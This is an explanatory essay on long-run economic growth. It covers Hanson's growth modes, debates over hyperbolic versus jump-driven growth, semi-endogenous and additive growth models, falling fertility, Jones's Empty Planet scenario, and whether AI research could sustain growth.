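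In Hanson's preferred version, two growth modes of size x and y combine into total output of (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The number a sets how suddenly one replaces the other. If a is 1, total output is their sum. A larger a gives a sharper switch, and a value close to zero gives a very gradual one. He estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and workers. For the change to industry he gets 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories, and industry in turn improved farming.

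| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 so far |

The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the three modes because they have more adjustable numbers than one hyperbola, so they should fit better whether or not they describe what happened.

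Hanson's version has also done badly since he published it. In his version, the farming and industrial parts are equal in 2020, so growth should then be halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5% a year, and still rising. Actual growth is about 3%. The slow growth of recent decades is a problem for both Hanson and Roodman.

Hanson then asks what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. Another step of that size would cut the doubling time of the world economy to about two weeks, and output would grow by a factor of 67 million in a year. Hanson calls these suggestions fantastic, but points out that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. His simpler version, which adds up four modes, gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.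 Both versions extrapolate from two or three transitions, and nothing in economic theory requires the next one to be like them.

### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the kind of population figures Kremer had used, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. The exponent wasn't clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval (the range of values that fit reasonably well) ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

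Kremer had reported nearly the opposite, that population predicts growth at all times after 4000 BCE. Two of his choices explain much of the difference. His data start a million years ago, so they include the shift from foraging to farming. He also gives more weight to longer intervals, which makes sense statistically, since a growth rate averaged over 5,000 years is less noisy than one averaged over 50. When Garfinkel weighted his data in the same way, the exponent was above zero for most of the period. But this depended mostly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, the result again disappeared until roughly the industrial revolution. The figures at both ends of that interval are guesses, so the finding is weak evidence either way.

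He then looked at archaeological studies that infer past populations from radiocarbon dates, on the principle that more people leave more bones and charcoal. Many of these show a burst of growth in one region, followed by a long flat stretch or even a decline. Researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspected that they had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for where growth took off. Garfinkel thought this possible, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is close to useless for this question.

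Other population studies find an uneven path. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* finds roughly exponential growth for about nine thousand years, then more than five centuries when population stayed near 200 million, and then renewed growth after the fall of the western Roman Empire. Yakovenko's break around 1693 is also consistent with a jump. But these studies have to rely on the same sort of early estimates, and having more figures doesn't help if many of them are interpolated.

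Garfinkel favors a jump mostly because of economic history. He argues that most prominent economic historians see the industrial revolution as a change in how growth worked, not as the continuation of a trend. A theory based on world population also doesn't explain why the revolution was so local. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress.

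In the historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worth inventing machines to replace workers, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. Growth then became self-reinforcing and spread to other countries.

### The replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman's main objection was that much of Garfinkel's essay argues against B = 1, the value in Kremer's simple model, even though any B above zero makes growth accelerate. Roodman's own estimate is well below 1. Rejecting B = 1 shows that Kremer's model makes growth accelerate too quickly, but it doesn't rule out accelerating growth.

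Garfinkel accepted this, explaining that he had started by testing B = 1 and never fully rewrote the essay around the weaker claim. His interval for the data before 1700 excludes 1, but it includes zero and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate. So the early data are consistent with both constant growth and fairly strong acceleration.

Christiano argues that if the early figures are worthless, they can't count against smooth acceleration either, and he thinks a single process with random shocks is a simpler assumption than two unexplained jumps. He also points to the period after 1500, where the data are better. World growth rose over several centuries, as smooth acceleration implies, instead of switching from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel replied that such a switch could easily take a few hundred years to spread around the world. The same period also included an unusual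 event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which allowed Europe and China to feed many more people. This would have raised population growth whatever the underlying law was.

They also disagreed about how many causes a jump can have. Garfinkel listed about seven ways in which industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including energy, transport, education, law and organized research. Christiano argued that having so many causes makes a jump less likely, because the changes would add up to something gradual unless they all came at once. Garfinkel thinks they came at roughly the same time, since each helped to bring about others, though he admits that the accounts of how this happened aren't very satisfying. Christiano finds the case for a jump stronger for the start of farming, when growing food overtook gathering it.

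The two readings may be closer than they look. The economic historian Anton Howes noted in the same discussion that a brilliant improvement to manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because almost everyone worked on farms. Technology could have improved gradually in a few small industries for centuries, and world output could have jumped only once those industries made up a large enough share of it.

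### What each reading implies for the future

If growth follows a smooth law, acceleration is normal and the last sixty years are the exception, so growth should speed up again once whatever is holding it back goes away. Christiano interprets the record more loosely. He thinks each doubling of output brings a significant chance of faster growth, but also that decades of slow growth make further stagnation more likely.

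Growth could accelerate again even if it rose in a few jumps before 1900. Garfinkel thinks that someone certain that growth came in jumps, and who knew only that there had been two, should still put the odds of at least one more above 50%. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that separate growth modes would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century, but considers such growth plausible either way.

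The timing of the next jump is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether one measures an era in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's farming mode dominated for almost seven thousand years, so in calendar years the industrial era has barely begun and the next jump could be millennia away. But industry has already lasted for more doublings than farming or hunting did, so by that measure the next jump is overdue. Depending on which past mode he uses and how he counts, Hanson's preferred model gives dates of 1976 and 1996, which had both passed before he finished the paper, and 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120.

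Growth may also never jump again. Roodman, whose model implies that an explosion is almost certain, told Garfinkel that growth may well have come in episodes, and that he puts significant weight on all of them being in the past.

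## Why did growth stop accelerating, and will the steady rate of the last century last?

The leading explanation is the demographic transition. From about 1880, birth rates in the richest economies fell even as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. This broke the ideas feedback loop, which would explain why growth stopped accelerating. It is harder to explain why growth then stayed close to 2% a year instead of slowing, and the most plausible answer implies that this rate won't last.

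### Fewer children or harder research?

The timing fits fairly well. In Davidson's graphs of US, English and French output, growth speeds up if the data start in 1700, but hardly at all if they start around 1900. World output kept accelerating until about the 1960s. That fits too, because poorer countries were catching up and world population growth didn't peak until 1963.

The pause in acceleration is probably too large to be due to chance. The leading economies have grown 10- to 15-fold since about 1900 without their growth rate rising. Davidson compares this with earlier pauses in the record of world output. Output rose by only about 70% from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and it didn't rise at all between 1200 and 1400. The current pause is shorter in years but covers far more growth, which suggests a systematic cause.

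Growth may also have stopped accelerating because research began to yield less. In Kremer's general model, the exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further invention. Charles Jones estimated φ at 0.5 from ten thousand years of population and income data, but US data from the twentieth century give about −2.1. Doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement about 1.4 times as hard if φ is 0.5, and more than eight times as hard if φ is −2.1.

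Davidson worked out what several growth models, including Kremer's, imply for values across this range.

| | Population rises with output | Population grows at its own steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | growth accelerates | growth is steady |
| φ = −2.1 | growth accelerates | growth is steady |

The pattern changes with how population behaves, but not with φ. He concludes that growth would have kept accelerating if people had gone on having more children as they got richer, even with the steeply falling research yields of the twentieth century, and that without that response the acceleration would have ended even if research had stayed much easier.

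One cell of the table is less certain than the others because it depends on land's share in production. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates if B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ) is positive, where 1−α is that share. With ψ = 1 and φ = −2.1, a land share of 10% gives B = 0.69 and growth accelerates strongly, while a share of one third gives B = −0.03 and growth slowly fades. The growing difficulty of research could therefore have ended the acceleration by itself in a farming economy, though probably not in an industrial one, where land matters much less.

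All these models also assume that more people produce more ideas, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who doubts that the ideas feedback loop drove growth before 1900. Davidson thinks it's reasonable to remain uncertain. The answer matters for forecasts because if falling birth rates ended the acceleration, anything that made higher output lead to more researchers again could restart it.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

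Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined assume that technology will keep improving at a constant percentage rate. Economists who try to derive that rate from something more basic usually find that it stays constant only if some parameter has an exact value, which is called a knife-edge condition.

Suppose the number of researchers is constant. As technology improves, the easy discoveries run out, which slows further progress, but researchers also get better tools, which speeds it up. Growth stays constant only if these two effects cancel exactly, which requires φ to be 1. If φ is lower, growth falls toward zero, and if it is higher, growth keeps accelerating. Davidson compares assuming that the effects cancel to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken leg, and expecting the injuries to balance exactly.

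Models based on machines instead of research have the same difficulty. In a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel, investment raises output both by giving workers more equipment and by helping firms learn better methods. Growth is steady only if doubling the equipment per worker makes each worker exactly twice as productive. Robert Solow, who founded modern growth theory, remarked that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck".

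In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec proved that this problem affects a wide class of growth models. In all of them, steady growth requires some condition that typical parameter values don't satisfy, and making the equations more elaborate doesn't remove it. But the theorem doesn't show that every such condition is implausible, as Growiec agreed in discussion with Davidson. For example, economists often assume that doubling all workers, machines and land exactly doubles output. That condition is also precise, but there is a good reason to expect it to hold, since one could build a copy of every factory.

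Growth can also look steady for a long time if φ is close to 1 but not equal to it. If growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers is constant, φ = 0.9 gives growth of 1.7% after a century and 1.25% after three. With φ = 1.1, growth is 2.5% after one century and 5% after three, and becomes infinite after 500 years. The 150-year record is too short and noisy to rule out such small departures from 1.

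Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) tries to avoid the knife-edge. In his model, firms invest in better technology, and growth would accelerate to infinity if the number of firms were fixed. But people also start new firms in search of profit, which spreads the economy's research over more firms, so each improves more slowly. New firms enter at just the pace that keeps overall growth constant.

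Davidson thinks highly of the paper but doubts that it succeeds. Its model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but a few large companies dominate many real industries. The model also implies that banning new firms would eventually make output infinite, so the freedom to start a company would be enormously harmful in the long run.

Peretto's model may also have a hidden knife-edge condition, because it assumes that a firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its level of technology, Z. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would no longer be steady if fixed costs rose with Z^0.9 instead. One could defend the assumption on the grounds that fixed costs might otherwise shrink to nothing or dwarf all other costs. The model therefore made Davidson only slightly more confident that steady growth will last.

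### The semi-endogenous model

With φ = 1, growth would also rise in proportion to the number of researchers. That number has increased enormously since 1930 and growth has not, so φ must be below 1. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model that accepts this and still produces steady growth. The growth rate of technology is

a·L^λ·A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and a is a constant. The exponent β is positive and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is the research equation from Kremer's general model, with λ in place of ψ and β in place of 1 − φ, except that L counts only researchers.

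For growth to be constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, then λn = βg, so the long-run growth rate is

g = λn/β.

The economy moves toward this rate by itself. If technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find faster than added researchers can offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, the added researchers more than offset the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. A small change in β changes the long-run rate only slightly, so β doesn't need to take an exact value.

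Economists call the model semi-endogenous because it explains technological progress by research but takes growth in the number of researchers as given. The share of workers who do research can't rise forever, so that growth must ultimately come from population growth. Steady economic growth therefore also requires the population to grow at a constant percentage rate. This assumption has some biological basis, since a population twice as large has about twice as many parents. It also roughly matches the twentieth century, but not United Nations projections for the twenty-first.

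The model also implies that better research policy can't permanently raise growth. Suppose λ/β is 0.38 and a government permanently doubles the number of researchers. Growth jumps at first, but new ideas then get harder to find more quickly, and the growth rate falls back to λn/β. Technology ends up about 30% higher than it would have been, because 2^0.38 is about 1.3.

Davidson puts about 75% of his weight on models of this kind as the explanation for the last century's steady growth. Charles Jones, who built the leading model in which that growth doesn't last, also wrote *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, which includes the standard straight-line chart of steady US income growth.

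### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the number of researchers needed to produce that growth. For decades, the density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about the same factor.

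They found that research productivity had declined in every industry, product and group of firms they studied. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since 1930, while research effort has grown more than twentyfold. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews these results alongside other studies and finds a similar pattern across varied fields.

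Ideas get harder to find at different rates in different fields. Davidson reports a φ of 0.8 for computer hardware, so β is only 0.2, compared with 3.1 for the whole economy. Chip research now takes far more people, but chips have also improved enormously, so each doubling has made the next one only slightly harder.

The main challenge is to how Bloom and his co-authors measure progress. They count a 1% improvement as the same amount of progress however advanced the technology already is. In 2021 Alexey Guzey and others pointed out that the results are very different if one counts absolute improvements instead. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) takes up their example of chips, where the number of transistors each researcher adds per year has increased a great deal. Philippon judges that Moore's Law is better than linear but worse than exponential.

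This changes what it means to say ideas are harder to find, but it does little to support the case for steady growth. If researchers keep adding the same absolute amount to a rising total, each addition is a smaller percentage of that total. By either measure, constant percentage growth requires more and more research.

Poor measurement of research may be a bigger problem. Formal research and development (R&D) is only part of the work that goes into innovation, and data from before the Second World War are mostly missing. If companies now report as R&D the kind of work that mechanics and engineers once did informally, research effort has grown less, and research productivity has fallen less, than the figures suggest.

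Growth also doesn't have to slow when ideas get harder to find, which is the main point of *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay that explains the debate to non-economists. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas always get harder to find, but growth can continue at the same rate as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough, so whether it lasts depends on where those researchers come from.

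### Where US growth since 1950 came from

In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), Fernald and Jones used the semi-endogenous model to break down the growth of US output per hour between 1950 and 2007. Research effort grew by 4.2% a year, and the stock of ideas added 1.61 percentage points to annual growth. Dividing 1.61 by 4.2 gives λ/β = 0.38. The points in the table are approximate.

| Source of growth | Points per year | Share of growth |
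|---|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.2 | 58% |
| More schooling | 0.4 | 20% |
| More people | 0.4 | about 20% |

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. The table implies that the share of workers in research rose by about 3% a year. If that share were 1% today and kept rising at that pace, the entire workforce would be doing research in about 150 years. Schooling also has a limit, because more years of study leave fewer years for work.

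An earlier paper, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002), similarly attributed 80% of recent US growth to rising schooling and research intensity.

Jones's later accounting, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), adds the better use of talent as a source of growth. In 1960, discrimination kept many talented women and Black men out of the jobs they would have been best at. Philippon cites an estimate that removing some of these barriers explains 20 to 40% of US labor productivity growth over the following decades. This source can also run out, because the gains end once people are in the right jobs.

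Jones concludes that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. According to *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, his accounting attributes about 1.7 points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s to temporary sources. The remaining 0.3 points could have continued indefinitely, but they depend on population growth.

The limits on schooling, research intensity and the better use of talent are hard to dispute, but the exact split of past growth among its sources is less certain. Fernald and Jones choose the ratio of 0.38 so that the growth in research accounts for all the growth in ideas, rather than measuring separately how much a researcher adds. If something else also improved technology, such as informal tinkering or better management, research contributed less than the table suggests. The calculation shows what the semi-endogenous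 model implies about the past, but can't by itself show that the model is right.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon questions whether growth was ever exponential. He looks at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technology. With US TFP in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% at first, but only half that after about 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1% after 60 years. Economists have puzzled over this slowdown in percentage growth for decades, but it is what one would expect if growth is additive, meaning that TFP rises by the same amount each year.

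To test this, he imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have data going back to 1947. One assumes growth by a constant percentage each year (exponential), and the other assumes growth by a constant amount (additive). Both models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but the additive forecast comes much closer to what happened between 1984 and 2019. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, errors in ten-year forecasts are 30 to 60% larger with the exponential model.

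Both models also fit 130 years of US income per head well in hindsight, so the straight line on Jones's chart is weaker evidence for constant percentage growth than it looks.

In a newer test, *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon gave the additive model an initial probability of only 10%, then updated that probability according to how well each model predicted US productivity ten years ahead. It stayed near 10% until the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%. Solow's original data ended in 1949, too early to distinguish between the two models. Productivity in Korea and Taiwan also rose by roughly constant amounts during their growth miracles, while the evidence from China is ambiguous.

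Philippon also argues that exponential growth has an implausible consequence. Suppose the US productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Output per hour today would be twice as high under exponential growth, because the early gain would keep compounding, but only about 15% higher under additive growth. It seems unlikely that getting electricity into factories two decades sooner would have doubled today's living standards.

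Income per head can still grow faster than total factor productivity (TFP), because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. If capital receives a third of income, income per head is proportional to TFP raised to the power 1.5. The table starts from Philippon's estimates for 2020, which put TFP at 3 and its growth at either 1.2% or 0.027 a year, and assumes that each pattern continues.

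| Year | Income if TFP grows 1.2% a year (2020 = 1) | Income if TFP rises 0.027 a year (2020 = 1) | Income growth under the additive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 2060 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0% |
| 2120 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.7% |
| 2320 | 210 | 7.1 | 0.4% |

The same data imply that people in 2320 will be either 210 times or seven times as rich as in 2020, depending on the model. Philippon stresses that his model doesn't predict stagnation, since the yearly gains in income keep getting larger forever. But the percentage growth rate of income falls toward zero, and by 2320 income would take about 240 years to double.

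The additive model has a problem over long periods too, because the yearly increase has jumped several times. In British data, Philippon finds that growth began between 1650 and 1700 and that the yearly increase became larger around 1830. In the United States, the yearly increase rose around 1930, as electricity spread through the economy. Callum Jones and colleagues estimate that it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. A forecast for the rest of the century made with the additive model in 1920 would have been far too pessimistic.

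If another such jump tripled the yearly increase in 2050, the additive forecast for income in 2120 would rise to 5.6 times the 2020 level, close to the exponential forecast of 6.0. So additive growth may be the better guide for the next few decades, while forecasts over centuries depend mostly on how often these jumps come and how large they are. Three jumps are too few to estimate either with any confidence.

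The additive pattern also fits awkwardly with the semi-endogenous model. If the number of researchers is constant, constant yearly increases imply β = 1, and Callum Jones and colleagues suggest the true value is close to this. But the number of researchers has grown rapidly, so if the standard figures for research effort are right, β must be well above 1 to keep the yearly increases from growing. The two papers show that constant percentage growth fits the data badly, but they don't establish that yearly increases stay constant whatever happens to research.

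### How the last century could mislead forecasters

Growth has varied somewhat around its 2% average. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones calculates that US growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. By one measure that Philippon uses, TFP growth fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to about 0.5% after 2010. A slowdown may therefore have already begun, though a decade or two of weak growth could also be due to chance.

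The semi-endogenous model gives a rough idea of how fast growth would fade if the growth of research effort dropped at once from 4.2% a year to 1%. With λ = 1 and λ/β = 0.38, the contribution of ideas to growth would fall from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0 after 20 years, 0.7 after 50 and 0.5 after a century, approaching 0.38 in the long run. If the population eventually stopped growing or shrank, even that contribution would disappear.

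Forecasts based on the last century could also be too pessimistic. Most people born in China and India during the twentieth century had little chance of becoming researchers at the frontier, and barriers kept many women from becoming inventors. Jones calls the search for this missed talent "finding new Einsteins". If it doubled the world's effective research effort over the next 50 years, annual growth would be up to about half a percentage point higher during that period, based on the same ratio of 0.38. This would offset much of the slowdown, but again only temporarily.

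Steady growth may also have depended on a series of great inventions. Electricity and computers didn't raise US growth, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that growth might have fallen without them, and that AI might be the next invention to keep it at 2% for a while longer. If so, growth would be slower in a century without a comparable invention and could be faster in one with a larger invention. Another possible explanation is that new technology doesn't change the growth rate.

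Over the last 150 years, the number of researchers kept rising, but each one had to be born, raised and educated. The record therefore contains no period when research effort stopped growing or when companies could turn extra output directly into more researchers, as they might if AI could do the research.

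## How could growth fall to near zero?

In the semi-endogenous model, growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, which suits the past, but women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) found that if the number of researchers falls along with the population, technology approaches a ceiling, so income per head stops growing.

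### The ceiling on technology

Jones simplifies the model by letting everyone contribute ideas, so that L is the whole population. If it shrinks at a constant rate η, there are L₀·e^(−ηt) people after t years. With λ = 1, technology grows at the rate

a·L₀·e^(−ηt)·A^(−β).

To solve this, put everything that involves A on one side, so that A^(β−1) dA = a·L₀·e^(−ηt) dt. Integrating from today's level, A₀, gives

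A^β = A₀^β + (β·a·L₀/η)·(1 − e^(−ηt)).

Today's growth rate, g, is a·L₀·A₀^(−β), so dividing by A₀^β leaves

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/η)·(1 − e^(−ηt)).

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks to zero, and the ratio of final to present technology approaches

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β).

An earlier version of the paper, *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2020), has an example in which technology grows by 2% a year today, β is 3 and the population shrinks by 1% a year. The ceiling is then the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, times today's level of technology. Income per head is proportional to technology in this model, so neither ever doubles from today's level.

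| Years from now | Population (today = 1) | Technology (today = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.67% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.36% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.04% |
| no end | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |

Most of the early slowdown would happen even if the population stayed constant, with growth still falling to 0.5% after 50 years. But a shrinking population also limits how far technology can ever advance. A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever does only as much research in total as today's population would do in 100 years. A constant population would reach that limit in a century and then keep improving its technology, though more and more slowly.

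The final level of technology depends heavily on β and η. The table gives this level as a multiple of today's, again starting from 2% growth.

| | Population shrinks 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| β = 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| β = 0 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

In the bottom row, income still reaches a ceiling even though ideas don't get harder to find. Stagnation therefore doesn't depend on the disputed measurements of research productivity, although they affect how rich people are when growth stops. The 2022 version of the paper starts with technology growing 1% a year instead of 2%. If the population shrinks 1% a year, final income in that version is 60 to 90% above today's.

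Jones points out that having fewer people to share the existing machines and buildings would raise income indefinitely only if the population shrank faster than this capital wore out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year at most, while capital wears out at 3 to 5% or more. The model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that people never lose knowledge, although the Tasmanians did when they stopped making bone tools. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall.

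### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

If the population shrinks, living standards stagnate as the number of people falls toward zero, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet. If the population grows, even slowly, the same equations lead to the Expanding Cosmos, in which more and more people get richer forever. The long-run growth rate of λn/β applies only if the population keeps growing; otherwise the long-run rate is zero. Whether growth lasts in this model therefore depends on whether families have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer than two children, a difference that is unremarkable for any one family.

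In the second half of the paper, Jones lets people in the model choose how many children to have. They weigh their wish for descendants against the time it takes to raise them, but ignore the chance that their children will have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones sets the model's parameters so that the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, then works out what an ideal government would choose if it took those ideas into account.

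If the government acts early, it chooses population growth that settles at 1.16% a year, and income per head ends up growing by 0.43% a year. People would spend 46% of their time raising children, compared with an eighth without the policy.

The best policy depends on how long a society waits to act. As the population falls and technology accumulates, each additional person's ideas add less to what everyone already knows. If the society acts while technology is still growing by 1% or even 0.25% a year, it reaches the Expanding Cosmos. But once growth has slowed to less than about 0.1%, new ideas are worth so little that even an ideal government would let the population decline, and the economy ends up on the Empty Planet. His equations imply that a society starting from 2% growth would have about 260 years to act, by which time its population would have fallen by almost three quarters.

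A society that acts late could still escape this trap by having more children. If its population kept growing, income growth would eventually recover. But the effort would no longer be worthwhile by the model's measure, the welfare of a family line. Jones acknowledges that the right measure is unclear when policy affects who will exist. The result also depends on how much ideas matter. If they are hard enough to find, the ideal government chooses the Empty Planet from the start.

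### How far births have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The world rate was 2.25 in 2024, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), and 2.2 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026).

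Global fertility may already be just below the replacement rate. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Aris (2026) explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the replacement rate for a rich country is 2.1 children per woman. The rate for the whole world is nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries.

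Fertility in most of the countries that produce new technology is far below the rate in Africa, a difference that the world average doesn't show. Africa's rate is still 4.1, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines: What's Really Happening With Global Fertility*, while Europe's is about 1.5 and East Asia's is 1.2. In the long run, a rate of 1.5 would shrink a population by roughly 1% a year, as in Jones's example, and a rate of 1.2 would shrink it by nearly 2%.

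World population will still grow for decades because past growth has left many women of childbearing age. The main projections, in billions, differ on how long this growth will last.

| Projection | Peak | Year of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, central (2024) | 10.3 | mid-2080s | 10.2 |
| Global Burden of Disease (2020) | 9.7 | 2064 | 8.8 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | about 9 | about 2056 | – |
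| United Nations, low fertility | 8.9 | 2053 | 7.0 |

The second row comes from *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, a study by an international health research project. The 2024 edition of the United Nations' population projections, still the latest in October 2026, gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

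Recent birth counts suggest that the central United Nations projection is too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that 37 countries had recorded about 9% fewer births than that projection implied. China's birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per thousand people, and Wood Mackenzie notes that the United Nations' central and low projections were 6.2 and 4.7.

Much of the disagreement is about whether low fertility recovers. The United Nations assumes a slight rebound in countries where women have fewer than two children. *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, from the American think tank AEI, traces this assumption to 39 countries where fertility fell below two and then rose for at least ten years. Such rebounds can mislead, because the yearly rate drops when women postpone having children and rises again when they stop postponing, even if the number they have over their lives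 doesn't change. Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore looked at lifetime births in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* and found that where these had fallen low, they hadn't recovered.

Few projections go beyond 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the United Nations figures until then and assumes that fertility in every country gradually moves toward the same rate afterwards. If that rate is 1.2 children per woman, the population falls to 1 billion by 2340 and halves again in the next 40 years. At 1.4, it reaches 1 billion in 2370.

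They also simulated recoveries, in which the population settles at about 8 billion if fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125, but at 2 to 4 billion if the return starts in 2175. These are conditional calculations, not forecasts. A projection of three centuries of low fertility could fail as the doomsday forecast of 1960 did, because people change how many children they have.

### Which remedies delay stagnation, and which prevent it?

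In this model, research effort has to keep growing to prevent stagnation. If a remedy multiplies effort by k once, and effort then shrinks with the population as before, the ceiling rises only to (1 + kβg/η)^(1/β).

Finding missed talent would add researchers, which could support growth for generations without preventing its eventual end. In Jones's example, doubling research effort raises the ceiling on technology from 1.9 to 2.4 times today's level, and a tenfold increase raises it to 3.9. If 1% of people do research today and everyone could somehow switch to it at once, the ceiling would be 8.4.

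More education has a similar limit. Better-trained people could make up for fewer people indefinitely only if their abilities kept growing exponentially from one generation to the next. But every child starts learning from nothing, and Jones sees no sign in the data that a year of schooling becomes more valuable with each generation.

Even if policies raised births all the way to the replacement rate, growth wouldn't continue at a constant rate. With a constant population and the same starting values, technology would take 117 years to double once and another 933 to double again. Technology would have no upper limit, but growth would still fall to nearly zero. Only policies that keep the population growing would prevent stagnation.

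So far, policy has done much less than that. Geruso and Spears conclude that incentives can change the timing of births considerably without much effect on how many children women have. Singapore's fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and its government has now committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in a single year. For 24 countries with fertility below 1.4 and populations past their peak, the UN Population Division put the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1%. But no country has tried paying parents anything like the full cost of raising a child, so the failure of existing incentives doesn't show that no policy could work.

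**Selection.** If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, they will make up a growing share of the population. Jones gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Israelis, whose fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such groups make up 1% of the world's population and grow by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 1% a year. The total population would fall for about 130 years, to 40% of its present size, and then start growing again. With β = 3, technology growth would eventually settle at about 0.7% a year, provided the growing groups contributed to research.

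Selection for high fertility could prevent stagnation, but only if enough children keep their parents' habits. If women in a high-fertility group have four children each and fewer than about half of those children have large families, the group shrinks. Its birth rate also has to stay high for centuries. Geruso and Spears, quoted by the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), observe that fertility is low or falling in religious populations as well as secular ones. Selection is plausible over several centuries, but it would probably come too late to prevent a long period of very slow growth.

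Jones also suggests that a population with low fertility could grow if people stopped dying. This would work if people kept having children throughout their longer lives. But if each woman still had only 1.5 children in total, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, and the population would level off even if nobody died. Economic growth would then fade, as it does with any constant population.

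**Machines that do research** could, unlike the other remedies, keep research effort growing however few people there are. The outcome depends largely on whether machines help researchers or replace them. AI that makes each researcher ten times as productive and then stops improving raises the ceiling to 3.9, just as ten times as many researchers would. If machines can do all of the work, and their total research capacity grows by 3% a year, technology keeps growing by 1% a year with β = 3. If some essential step still needs people, their falling numbers could hold back the rest of the research.

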